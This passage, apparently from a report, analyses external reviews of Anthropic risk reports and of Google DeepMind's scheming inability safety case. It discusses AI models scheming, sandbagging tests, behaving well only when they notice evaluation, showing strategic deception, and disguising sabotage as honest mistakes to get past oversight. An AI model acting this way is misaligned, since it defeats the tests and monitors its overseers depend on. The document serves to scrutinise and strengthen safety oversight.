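Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 had probably performed worse on it than reported. As with OpenAI's ProtocolQA test, the error had made the model look more dangerous than it was. METR became slightly less worried about this result but slightly more suspicious that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected errors.

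Finally, the Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed the pilot and Opus 4.6 reports, and METR saw the team's drafts. Some of the improvements may have come from that team, or from Anthropic's authors rereading their own work.

### Relying on evidence from after the release

METR agreed with Anthropic partly because several weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 had brought no major incidents or dramatic new abilities. In March it wrote that it would have been less confident without this evidence. In May it wrote that, with only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It would also have asked for much more information and might have labelled some issues "critical".

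This matters a great deal before release, when reviewers have no record of public use to draw on. METR's May review suggests that a reviewer who read the same argument before release would have rejected it or demanded better evidence. Anthropic might then have run a better survey or new tests, or it might have released the model anyway, and a review done after release can't show which.

Public use is also better evidence about some risks than others. If Opus 4.6 could automate a whole field of research, some of its many users would probably have noticed within months and said so. A lack of incidents is weaker evidence against hidden sabotage, because a model that was waiting for a better opportunity would cause none either. Anthropic acknowledged this in its February report, but thought a current model very unlikely to wait like this, partly because it would expect to see some failed attempts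 first.

One of Anthropic's February ratings turned out to be too low, in a part of the *Risk Report* that METR had not reviewed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in its next risk report because the original assessment had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. The problem was outside METR's remit, but it was also an omission, which is difficult to detect for any reviewer who works mainly from the developer's own account.

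### Anthropic's power to block publication

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked all three reviews before publication. For the pilot review, METR had an informal understanding that this check was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. In 2026, Anthropic had explicit powers to redact sensitive information and a general veto over publication. METR could tell readers if Anthropic had redacted anything.

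Anthropic did not use the veto. METR reworded one minor issue in the March reviews to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. According to METR, none of its major conclusions relied on the omitted details. The May reviews had no redactions.

A veto can still influence a reviewer who wants to publish and to be invited back, and METR's other ties to AI developers raise a similar concern. Readers cannot know whether METR softened anything before Anthropic saw it. Two facts suggest that the effect was limited. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if no review appeared. The May review, which called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, also came out under the same terms. METR nevertheless wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

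On April 29, 2026, Anthropic gave up some control over who reviews its work. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can now request an external review of a risk report and has the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

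## A Google DeepMind safety case reviewed from published material

METR could ask Anthropic for missing facts and read passages that the public never saw, but most critics of a safety case have only the published text. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, dated April 27, 2026, shows how much such critics can find. The six reviewers had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning. A Google DeepMind researcher clarified the main claim before they started, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on public material.

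The safety case is in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a May 2025 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already available by then. Fortune (2025) had reported in April that Google had not yet published a model card for it, the usual summary of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release. The review appeared about a year later, so it could only affect later models and documents.

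### DeepMind's argument

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind did not try to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro had good goals, which is very hard to do. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming even if its goals were bad, because that would take two abilities:

- Stealth is the ability to get around human oversight without anyone noticing.
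- Situational awareness is the ability to work out details of the setting in which the model operates, and to use them.

If H stands for "the model can cause severe harm", S for "it has top human-level stealth" and A for "it has basic situational awareness", the argument is:

1. H → (S and A). Severe harm requires both abilities.
2. Not S, or not A. The model lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore, not H.

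The logic is valid, so the conclusion must be true if both premises are.

DeepMind supported the first premise by comparing AI models to employees. It claimed that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model watched at least as closely would need the same exceptional skill. For the second premise, DeepMind gave the model five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two of them. In a stealth test, the model works in customer support and can close more tickets by breaking the rules, as long as it avoids occasional checks. In an awareness test, a setting limits how much the model can write at once, and the model can finish its task only by noticing the limit and changing it.

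The "or" in the second premise may give the argument less margin than it appears to, because the stealth tests and the awareness tests could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each set of tests has a 10% chance of having missed a real ability. If the two errors are unrelated, there is a 1% chance that both sets are wrong. But a model that fails tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, could fool both sets at once, and the chance could then be as high as 10%.

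Barrett and colleagues object that either ability alone might be enough to cause severe harm. A model with stealth but no situational awareness could receive the information it needs in its instructions, and one with awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. If this is right, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both abilities. The chance of an error in at least one set of tests is then 19%, assuming the errors are independent.

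### Assurance 2.0 step by step

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, which aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, who helped to create the method, is also an author of the review, so its favourable view of the method is partly a self-assessment. The main steps were:

1. **Scope.** The reviewers asked which decision the safety case supports, what it promises, which system and setting it covers, and when it expires.
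2. **System model.** They listed the parts of the system that affect safety. Their model has eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. By their account, DeepMind's tests covered only the language model itself.
3. **Risk pathways.** They worked out their own routes to severe harm and used them to decide how strong the evidence needed to be.
4. **Logical check.** They checked that the case defines its terms and that an argument connects each piece of evidence to a claim.
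5. **Defeaters.** Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, wrote down every doubt they could find and then criticised each other's work.
6. **Weighing of evidence.** They asked whether each test result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false.
7. **Counter-cases.** They wrote structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

The review lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already acknowledged in its paper. For example, DeepMind had pointed out that an AI might act too fast for people to oversee it. DeepMind deserves credit for this candour, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. Three of the other ten defeaters make nearly the same point, that the surrounding system can supply information or access that the model would otherwise have to find for itself. As with METR's counts of issues,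 this overlap means there are fewer separate objections than the total of 20.

That repeated point is one of the review's best. A model with memory might learn about its surroundings over many sessions, but most of DeepMind's awareness tests last only one. A model that can use tools might also chain small actions that look harmless to a monitor that checks them one at a time. The reviewers did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could do this inside Google, and they rated each pathway's plausibility by their own judgement.

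### Undefined harm and an unclear setting

DeepMind's paper does not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers reply that society has not agreed on one, so the developer must say what its own case covers. They count harm as severe if a single incident causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, a threshold they based on a New York AI law and a British government risk scale.

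It is also unclear whether the "internal deployment" covered by the safety case is limited to Google DeepMind or extends to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A model that helps a few researchers has fewer ways to cause a disaster than one that edits code for Android or Google Cloud.

DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. Barrett and colleagues point out that the company would spend those months improving some of the abilities that the model lacks, according to the case. These abilities, such as planning and understanding context, make a model more useful as well as more dangerous. The reviewers want DeepMind to state what observation would invalidate the case.

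The main claim also varies within the paper. In DeepMind's diagram of the argument, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text mostly limits this to harm through scheming, and the wording in the abstract is "almost certainly incapable". The broader claim in the diagram was apparently intentional, since the reviewers understood that DeepMind expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

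Several of the reviewers' objections apply only to the broad version of DeepMind's main claim. In one of their scenarios, an engineer lets a coding agent change the configuration of a live system, a colleague approves the change, and normal traffic brings down Google Cloud for airlines and hospitals. The agent needs neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause this outage, but it isn't scheming either. DeepMind could answer the objection by adding "through scheming" to its main claim, as the reviewers recommend, but the case would then not cover harm from ordinary errors.

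### The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures

To challenge the first premise, the reviewers looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight and without exceptional stealth. They describe two cases:

- On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated cost was $2 billion or more in Britain alone.
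- On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's failure met the threshold, but whether it "significantly" harmed humanity is debatable because DeepMind gives no definition.

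Both failures were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument is about deliberate misconduct. In one box of its diagram, DeepMind claims that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", and the CrowdStrike failure is a counterexample if the harm was severe enough. But in the accompanying text, DeepMind claims only that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from *sabotaging* or taking over the company, which an accident does not contradict.

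The accidents are still relevant because they weaken the inference that a saboteur would need exceptional stealth to get past ordinary oversight. If a disastrous change can pass review when nobody is hiding anything, a deliberate change that looks like the same mistake might pass too. The saboteur would need access and a believable error, which is much less demanding than matching the stealth of the most capable humans.

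However, exposure could end a saboteur's attempts, while an engineer whose honest mistake is caught can fix it and carry on. This matters because a saboteur might need many attempts, just as very few of the many changes engineers make cause a disaster. If each attempt has a chance p of causing severe harm and a chance q of exposing the saboteur, the chance of succeeding before exposure is p / (p + q). To illustrate with invented numbers, if p is one in 10,000 and q is one in 100, this is about 1%. If colleagues take nearly every bad change for an honest mistake, q might also be one in 10,000, and the chance rises to 50%. DeepMind would therefore need to measure both how often staff catch a planted flaw and how often they realise that someone planted it.

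The reviewers mention a better example only briefly, in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised trades that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had deliberately hidden despite ordinary oversight. The loss was well above the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind could reply that Kerviel was exceptionally good at hiding his trades, but it would then have to explain how much skill counts as "top human-level", another term that its paper does not define precisely.

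### How much the tests prove

Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model realises that it must change a configuration file to finish its task, so Barrett and colleagues count only about three distinct tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without situational awareness fails a test 90% of the time, and a model with it still fails 60% of the time because it gives up too soon or uses its tools badly. Each failure is 1.5 times as likely if the model lacks awareness. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that it lacks awareness by about 86, but three would multiply them by only 3.4.

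The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative. One tests whether the model can cover its tracks, and the other whether it can get prohibited content past a monitor. In another test, which measures influence over people's decisions, current models changed the decision undetected 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers count this as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, though they consider it more a test of persuasion than of stealth.

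Overall, they judged that the tests moderately support the claim that the model cannot do these particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. This is a fair reading of a small set of tests, and it does not imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the tests from several angles, but its results "were not directly useful". They reported no numerical scores because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much, and they recommend weighing the evidence this way only if time permits. The team also skipped a formal assessment of confidence in the whole case because too many defeaters were unresolved for it to be worthwhile.

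The first counter-case collects the objections to the tests, and DeepMind had already admitted that sandbagging, one of the most serious, was possible. The reviewers also make a much more general objection there, that safety-critical industries typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Showing this by testing alone, at the 95% confidence level, would take about three billion tests without a failure. No developer could run that many, so the objection applies equally to good and bad safety cases based on behavioural tests. It is a reason to add other kinds of evidence. In the third counter-case, the reviewers ask for some of these, such as proof that the company controls changes to the model between tests and that someone has the authority to stop a deployment.

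The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for one that supports a deployment decision. If this one was only a research sketch, DeepMind never promised to include many of the things they found missing. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do. Explicit arguments are easier to criticise than vague ones, which gives companies a reason to be vague. The reviewers recognise that published criticism could also discourage companies from sharing safety cases.

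### What the first reading found

Before the structured part of the review, each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. They already agreed that the case was incomplete. Their combined notes included many of the problems they later examined in more detail, and reviewers with more experience of AI, model testing and safety engineering found more of these problems.

The six weeks of structured work that followed turned suspicions into specific findings. A careful reader might suspect that the awareness tests are narrow, but a reviewer had to go through all eleven to find that nine are alike. Another checked the sources behind the first premise. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for its claim about human oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. One of the papers DeepMind cites on the need for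 situational awareness also describes failures that don't require it.

The structured work also left some early concerns behind. At the end, the reviewers went back to their first list and found four significant points that they had not developed:

- The case considers whether the model is able to scheme but not whether it is inclined to.
- It treats the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part.
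- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- It is unclear whether the argument depends on the model's inability or on the company's controls.

The last point deserved more attention. The first premise assumes good oversight when it sets how stealthy a model must be to cause severe harm. If oversight gets worse, a less stealthy model could cause such harm, and the same test scores would no longer support the conclusion. Although the argument seems to be about the model, it therefore depends partly on how DeepMind supervises it.

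Leaving out the model's inclinations is easier to defend, because an inability argument is meant to avoid that question. But the inclinations matter more when the inability is less certain. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% of those run by a "red-teaming auditor".

This was not a fair comparison of structured and unstructured critique. The same reviewers did both, they had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before their first reading, and they spent far longer on the structured work. They also did not publish the full list from their first reading, so others can't count what the later steps added. A proper comparison would give two similar groups the same safety case and the same number of hours, and teach the structured method to only one group. Still, the quick first reading showed that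 the case was incomplete. The reviewers say that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case on that basis and asked for the missing material. A developer with only a few weeks before a release may do best to start by having several experienced people read the case independently.

### What access would have settled

Some of the reviewers' concerns needed only an answer from DeepMind. Others are clear from the published text, and a few would take new experiments to settle.

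| Concern | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether DeepMind used the case when it decided to deploy the model | An answer from DeepMind |
| What "severe harm" and "internal deployment" mean | Definitions from DeepMind |
| Who checks the model's work and who can stop it | DeepMind's internal procedures |
| Whether DeepMind did a fuller analysis of the risks | The analysis, if it exists |
| The main claim is broader than the argument | The published text |
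| Nine of the eleven awareness tests are alike | The published text |
| DeepMind leaves its own defeaters unresolved | The published text |
| Whether the model failed tests on purpose | New experiments |
| Whether staff would catch deliberate sabotage | Trials with planted flaws |

The lack of access made more work for the reviewers, who had to write their own definition of severe harm, system model and list of risk pathways. Some of that work might have been unnecessary if DeepMind had shared its versions. But the argument would still have failed with access, because defining "internal deployment" makes the claim clearer without making the awareness tests more varied.

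Reviewers without access also have to trust the facts the developer reports, so they could not have discovered an error like the missing survey answer that METR found at Anthropic. They can still check whether the conclusion follows from those facts, and the review does this thoroughly.

### Similar faults in other AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues found some of the same problems when they examined 13 publications on AI safety cases, which did not include DeepMind's scheming case. Most were sketches, templates and company policies, so the paper is better evidence about the methods AI researchers recommend than about the safety cases companies have used for releases.

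Feakins and colleagues criticise one template for attaching evidence directly to a claim without an argument to connect them. The reviewers of DeepMind's case made the same complaint about its stealth tests. Feakins and colleagues also find the definition of harm unclear. Some of the publications consider only catastrophes that cost billions of dollars or kill thousands of people. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who decides. In older industries, engineers first list the hazards, then reduce each risk and record what remains, and the safety case explains and justifies that work. If the safety case comes first, it can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision already made.

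They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. If the researchers then leave out the methods used there, the justification no longer applies. This is a strong point about consistency, but it doesn't show that the older methods work. Ibrahim Habli, one of the paper's authors, had found very little research on that question. This paper and the review of DeepMind's case both draw on the traditions of safety engineering, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

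### DeepMind's later documents

Barrett and colleagues do not say whether DeepMind commented on their draft, and they report no changes to the safety case. DeepMind's later publications contain some relevant changes, but none that clearly resulted from the review.

Google DeepMind was already using the argument in its release reports before the review appeared. In November 2025 it repeated that severe harm from misalignment requires both stealth and situational awareness, and reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges. Outside testers had found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances, but DeepMind's experts considered severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked enough of the two abilities. The reviewers do not cite this report, but it makes their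 criticism more important because DeepMind was relying on the inability argument to discount a worrying result.

On April 17, 2026, ten days before the date on the review, Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. DeepMind may have seen the draft review by then, but the framework does not mention it. Three of the reviewers' concerns are relevant to the new version:

- **Internal deployment.** The framework now defines this as release to Google employees for internal use. It has a separate category for high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research.
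- **Stealth and situational awareness.** These now have a formal threshold, and Google promises periodic risk assessments for any model that reaches it. In the September 2025 version, Google had treated its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.
- **Severe harm.** The glossary still does not define it.

A model reaches the new threshold if it can get around "basic oversight mechanisms". DeepMind had used almost the same definition in its November report, so the wording did not come from the review, although it sounds like a lower bar than top human-level stealth and the reviewers had recommended lowering the bar. The new threshold is also below the "critical" levels, so a model that reaches it needs a risk assessment but not a safety case.

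In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a GovAI staff member welcomes the earlier threshold but calls its definition "notably vague" because the framework doesn't specify which tests would show that a model has reached it.

Sandbagging has since received more attention. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. DeepMind had listed the problem among its own defeaters in 2025, so it may well have added the section without prompting from the review.

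## Light and deep access to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

The outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case worked almost entirely from published text. METR had better access when it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For the section on misalignment, it read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. For the section on automated research, it also spent eleven weeks studying company data and interviewing staff. The sections differ in subject as well as access, so comparing the two reviews does not isolate the effect of access.

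### The report and the two reviews

Anthropic published the report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web. It raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model it has no plans to ship. It also rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic was less confident in this last rating than before because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

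| | Review of October 20 | Review of November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Section | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Risks from automated research and development |
| What METR used | The internal report | The private report, internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's powers | To veto the review or redact any part of it | To redact non-public information |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
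| Days after the report's publication | 67 | 83 |

The second review was part of a larger project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The redactions in the table are those METR reported for this assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. That is roughly six and a half person-months, compared with four for the review of DeepMind's safety case.

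### Reviewing misalignment from the document alone

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". Anthropic engaged them before it announced better access for evaluators in October. Anthropic could have blocked the review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks, though they made small changes to wording and method after hearing from it.

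The argument they reviewed is more elaborate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which had four general claims. Anthropic now makes eight:

1. Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context is low.
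5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The company has considered the threats well enough.
8. The risk that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model is low.

A reader with only the document can test how these claims fit together. For example, Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how it trained the models in question, and its tests of their alignment. It judges that each line makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that the misalignment is "very unlikely".

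That step depends on how separate the four lines are, because one fault could weaken several at once, as it could with DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness. Evaluation awareness could be one such fault, since a model that behaves well whenever it notices a test would distort both the current tests and the record of earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. METR had raised the same problem in its reviews of the pilot report and the Opus 4.6 report, but it had asked for an investigation, which goes further than listing a limitation.

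It is much harder to check from a document whether a safeguard works. Claim 5 depends partly on Anthropic's monitoring of how staff and models use AI inside the company. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone reading a description of those systems would probably have missed these vulnerabilities, since the people who wrote it did not know about them either.

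### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The second review's most important finding concerns Anthropic's statement, in the public version of the report, that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

A factor of two has a special status in Anthropic's policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in the version that took effect in July. Anthropic reaches it when:

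- it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research
- the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

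The public wording was technically consistent with the private figure, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a difference of 1.5% is tiny compared with any realistic margin of error. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2 (an invented but modest figure), the chance that the true value was above 2 would be about 44%. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, and the best guess was really 1.8, the chance would still be about 16%. A reader who saw only "not yet" would reasonably have assumed something much lower.

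In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The disagreement was therefore about whether the models had crossed that threshold, not about how dangerous they were.

Two errors that came to light in earlier reviews, one in OpenAI's ProtocolQA test and the other in one of Anthropic's sabotage tests, had made a model look more dangerous than it was. In this case, Anthropic's public text was more reassuring than its private analysis. People worry about this kind of problem with self-reporting, and METR was able to publish it even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information.

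METR could have made this correction without spending eleven weeks at the company, because the figures were in the private report. The reviewers of the misalignment section also had an internal version of the report, so even light access may be enough to catch a public summary that is worded more confidently than the document it summarizes. Critics with only the published text, like those who reviewed DeepMind's case, could not have seen the difference.

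### What "twice as fast" measures

Several figures for Anthropic's acceleration are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI speeds up its research |
| 1.97 | The acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, as METR calculated it |
| 1.9 | Growth in Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, relative to its earlier growth |
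| 1.4 | METR's estimate when it includes other developers' models |
| About 2 | METR's overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks |
| About 12 | How much faster staff said their best internal model made their own work |

The last figure comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. METR treated them as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa. Even so, a calculation by Cotra shows that one would expect a large gap between this figure and the others.

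Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the quality of the methods. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one unit, methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast as before. If methods had originally contributed twice as much as computing power, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

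Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speed of improvement, which implies four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the present labour figure to about ten, with a lot of uncertainty. This is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the model is simple and the staff figure comes from an emoji poll, so their agreement is weak support for either.

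The calculation can also be run in reverse. If AI only doubled the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). With equal contributions from methods and computing power, overall progress would be only about a fifth faster. A claim that research has or has not sped up "by a factor of 2" can therefore mean very different things, depending on whether it refers to researchers' labour or to the progress of the models. Reviewers should first ask which the developer means.

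METR based its own figure on the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test tasks were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

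METR offered two explanations for why the result was lower, at 1.4, when other developers' models were included. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do. Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast", but the team said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

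Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic has crossed its threshold is reasonable, but METR's more cautious "plausible" fits the evidence better. The policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If its fastest earlier rate was 20% above the average for the period, an acceleration of 1.9 shrinks to about 1.6. Cotra also reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which implies that it did not think it had done so yet.

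### What the eleven weeks added

Deep access mattered more for explaining the acceleration than for finding the discrepancy between the two versions of the report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who knew only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR also had test scores for unreleased models, which made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

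METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Public launch dates are a poor substitute because staff may have been using a model to help build its successor for some time before the launch.

If Anthropic had increased its training compute faster than before, its models could have improved faster without any help from AI. The internal data let METR confidently rule out this rival explanation for the acceleration.

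In interviews, staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain.

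The answers to these questions determine whether the second condition of the threshold holds, and reviewers could not have found them by reading alone. In May, METR had to judge the previous report's section on automated research largely from a survey of 16 employees. In November, it could compare what staff said with records of computing power, hiring and test scores.

Even this access had limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer, so METR relied on Anthropic's measurements of what those models could do. Over the eleven weeks, METR could therefore have missed an error in how Anthropic ran a test.

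### The redacted evidence

As a condition of access, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR kept the right to tell readers when redactions affected a finding, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

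According to Mowshowitz, the removed material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Cotra adds that it included METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the continuing acceleration. Both are central to how worried anyone should be.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

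The reason for the redactions is credible. A detailed account of how a leading company doubled its pace would interest every competitor, and helping them all speed up could itself be dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers can see an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, but not most of what persuaded the majority of the team to settle near the middle. Even Cotra, a METR employee, had not seen the unredacted text and had to argue from the public version.

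Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. The redacted evidence may have justified confidence on some points and doubt on others.

In Scripps News' version of the Associated Press story, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the summary line gives the result as "around twice as quickly" and attributes it to an independent monitoring group. Most readers will not examine the evidence closely and will rely on the reviewer's name instead, much as a journal editor may be reassured by a respected discussant's involvement.

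The October review had no redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed it, while redactions removed much of the evidence from the November assessment. This difference does not show that Anthropic was more open in October, because reviewers who see little secret information write little that needs redacting. The share of a review that remains after a developer's checks is therefore a bad measure of the developer's openness, since it can be highest when the reviewer knew least.

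Giving a second organisation the same access would reduce the need for trust, because it could publish an independent estimate without revealing the evidence. Mowshowitz supports another proposal, that the US Congress should subpoena the material. Each additional reader increases the risk that secrets will leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

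### The access terms of October 15

Anthropic made deep access a more general arrangement while METR was still at work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The month before, Anthropic had committed to stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

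Anthropic gave METR's six-member team company equipment, a workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's conclusions. METR had asked for this change after its reviews in the spring.

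Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Withholding commercially sensitive information seriously restricts any review of automated research, because such a review is mostly about computing power and training. A review of misalignment might lose less, since the results of many behavioural tests would be of little use to a competitor.

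Giving up the veto is still a real concession, because a company with a veto can suppress an unwelcome review. If it can only redact, it has to let the conclusion stand, and readers can tell where text is missing as long as the reviewer may say so. In METR's November review, the conclusion stood and METR could say where the redactions were. Readers learned that the threshold had plausibly been crossed, even though they could not inspect most of the evidence.

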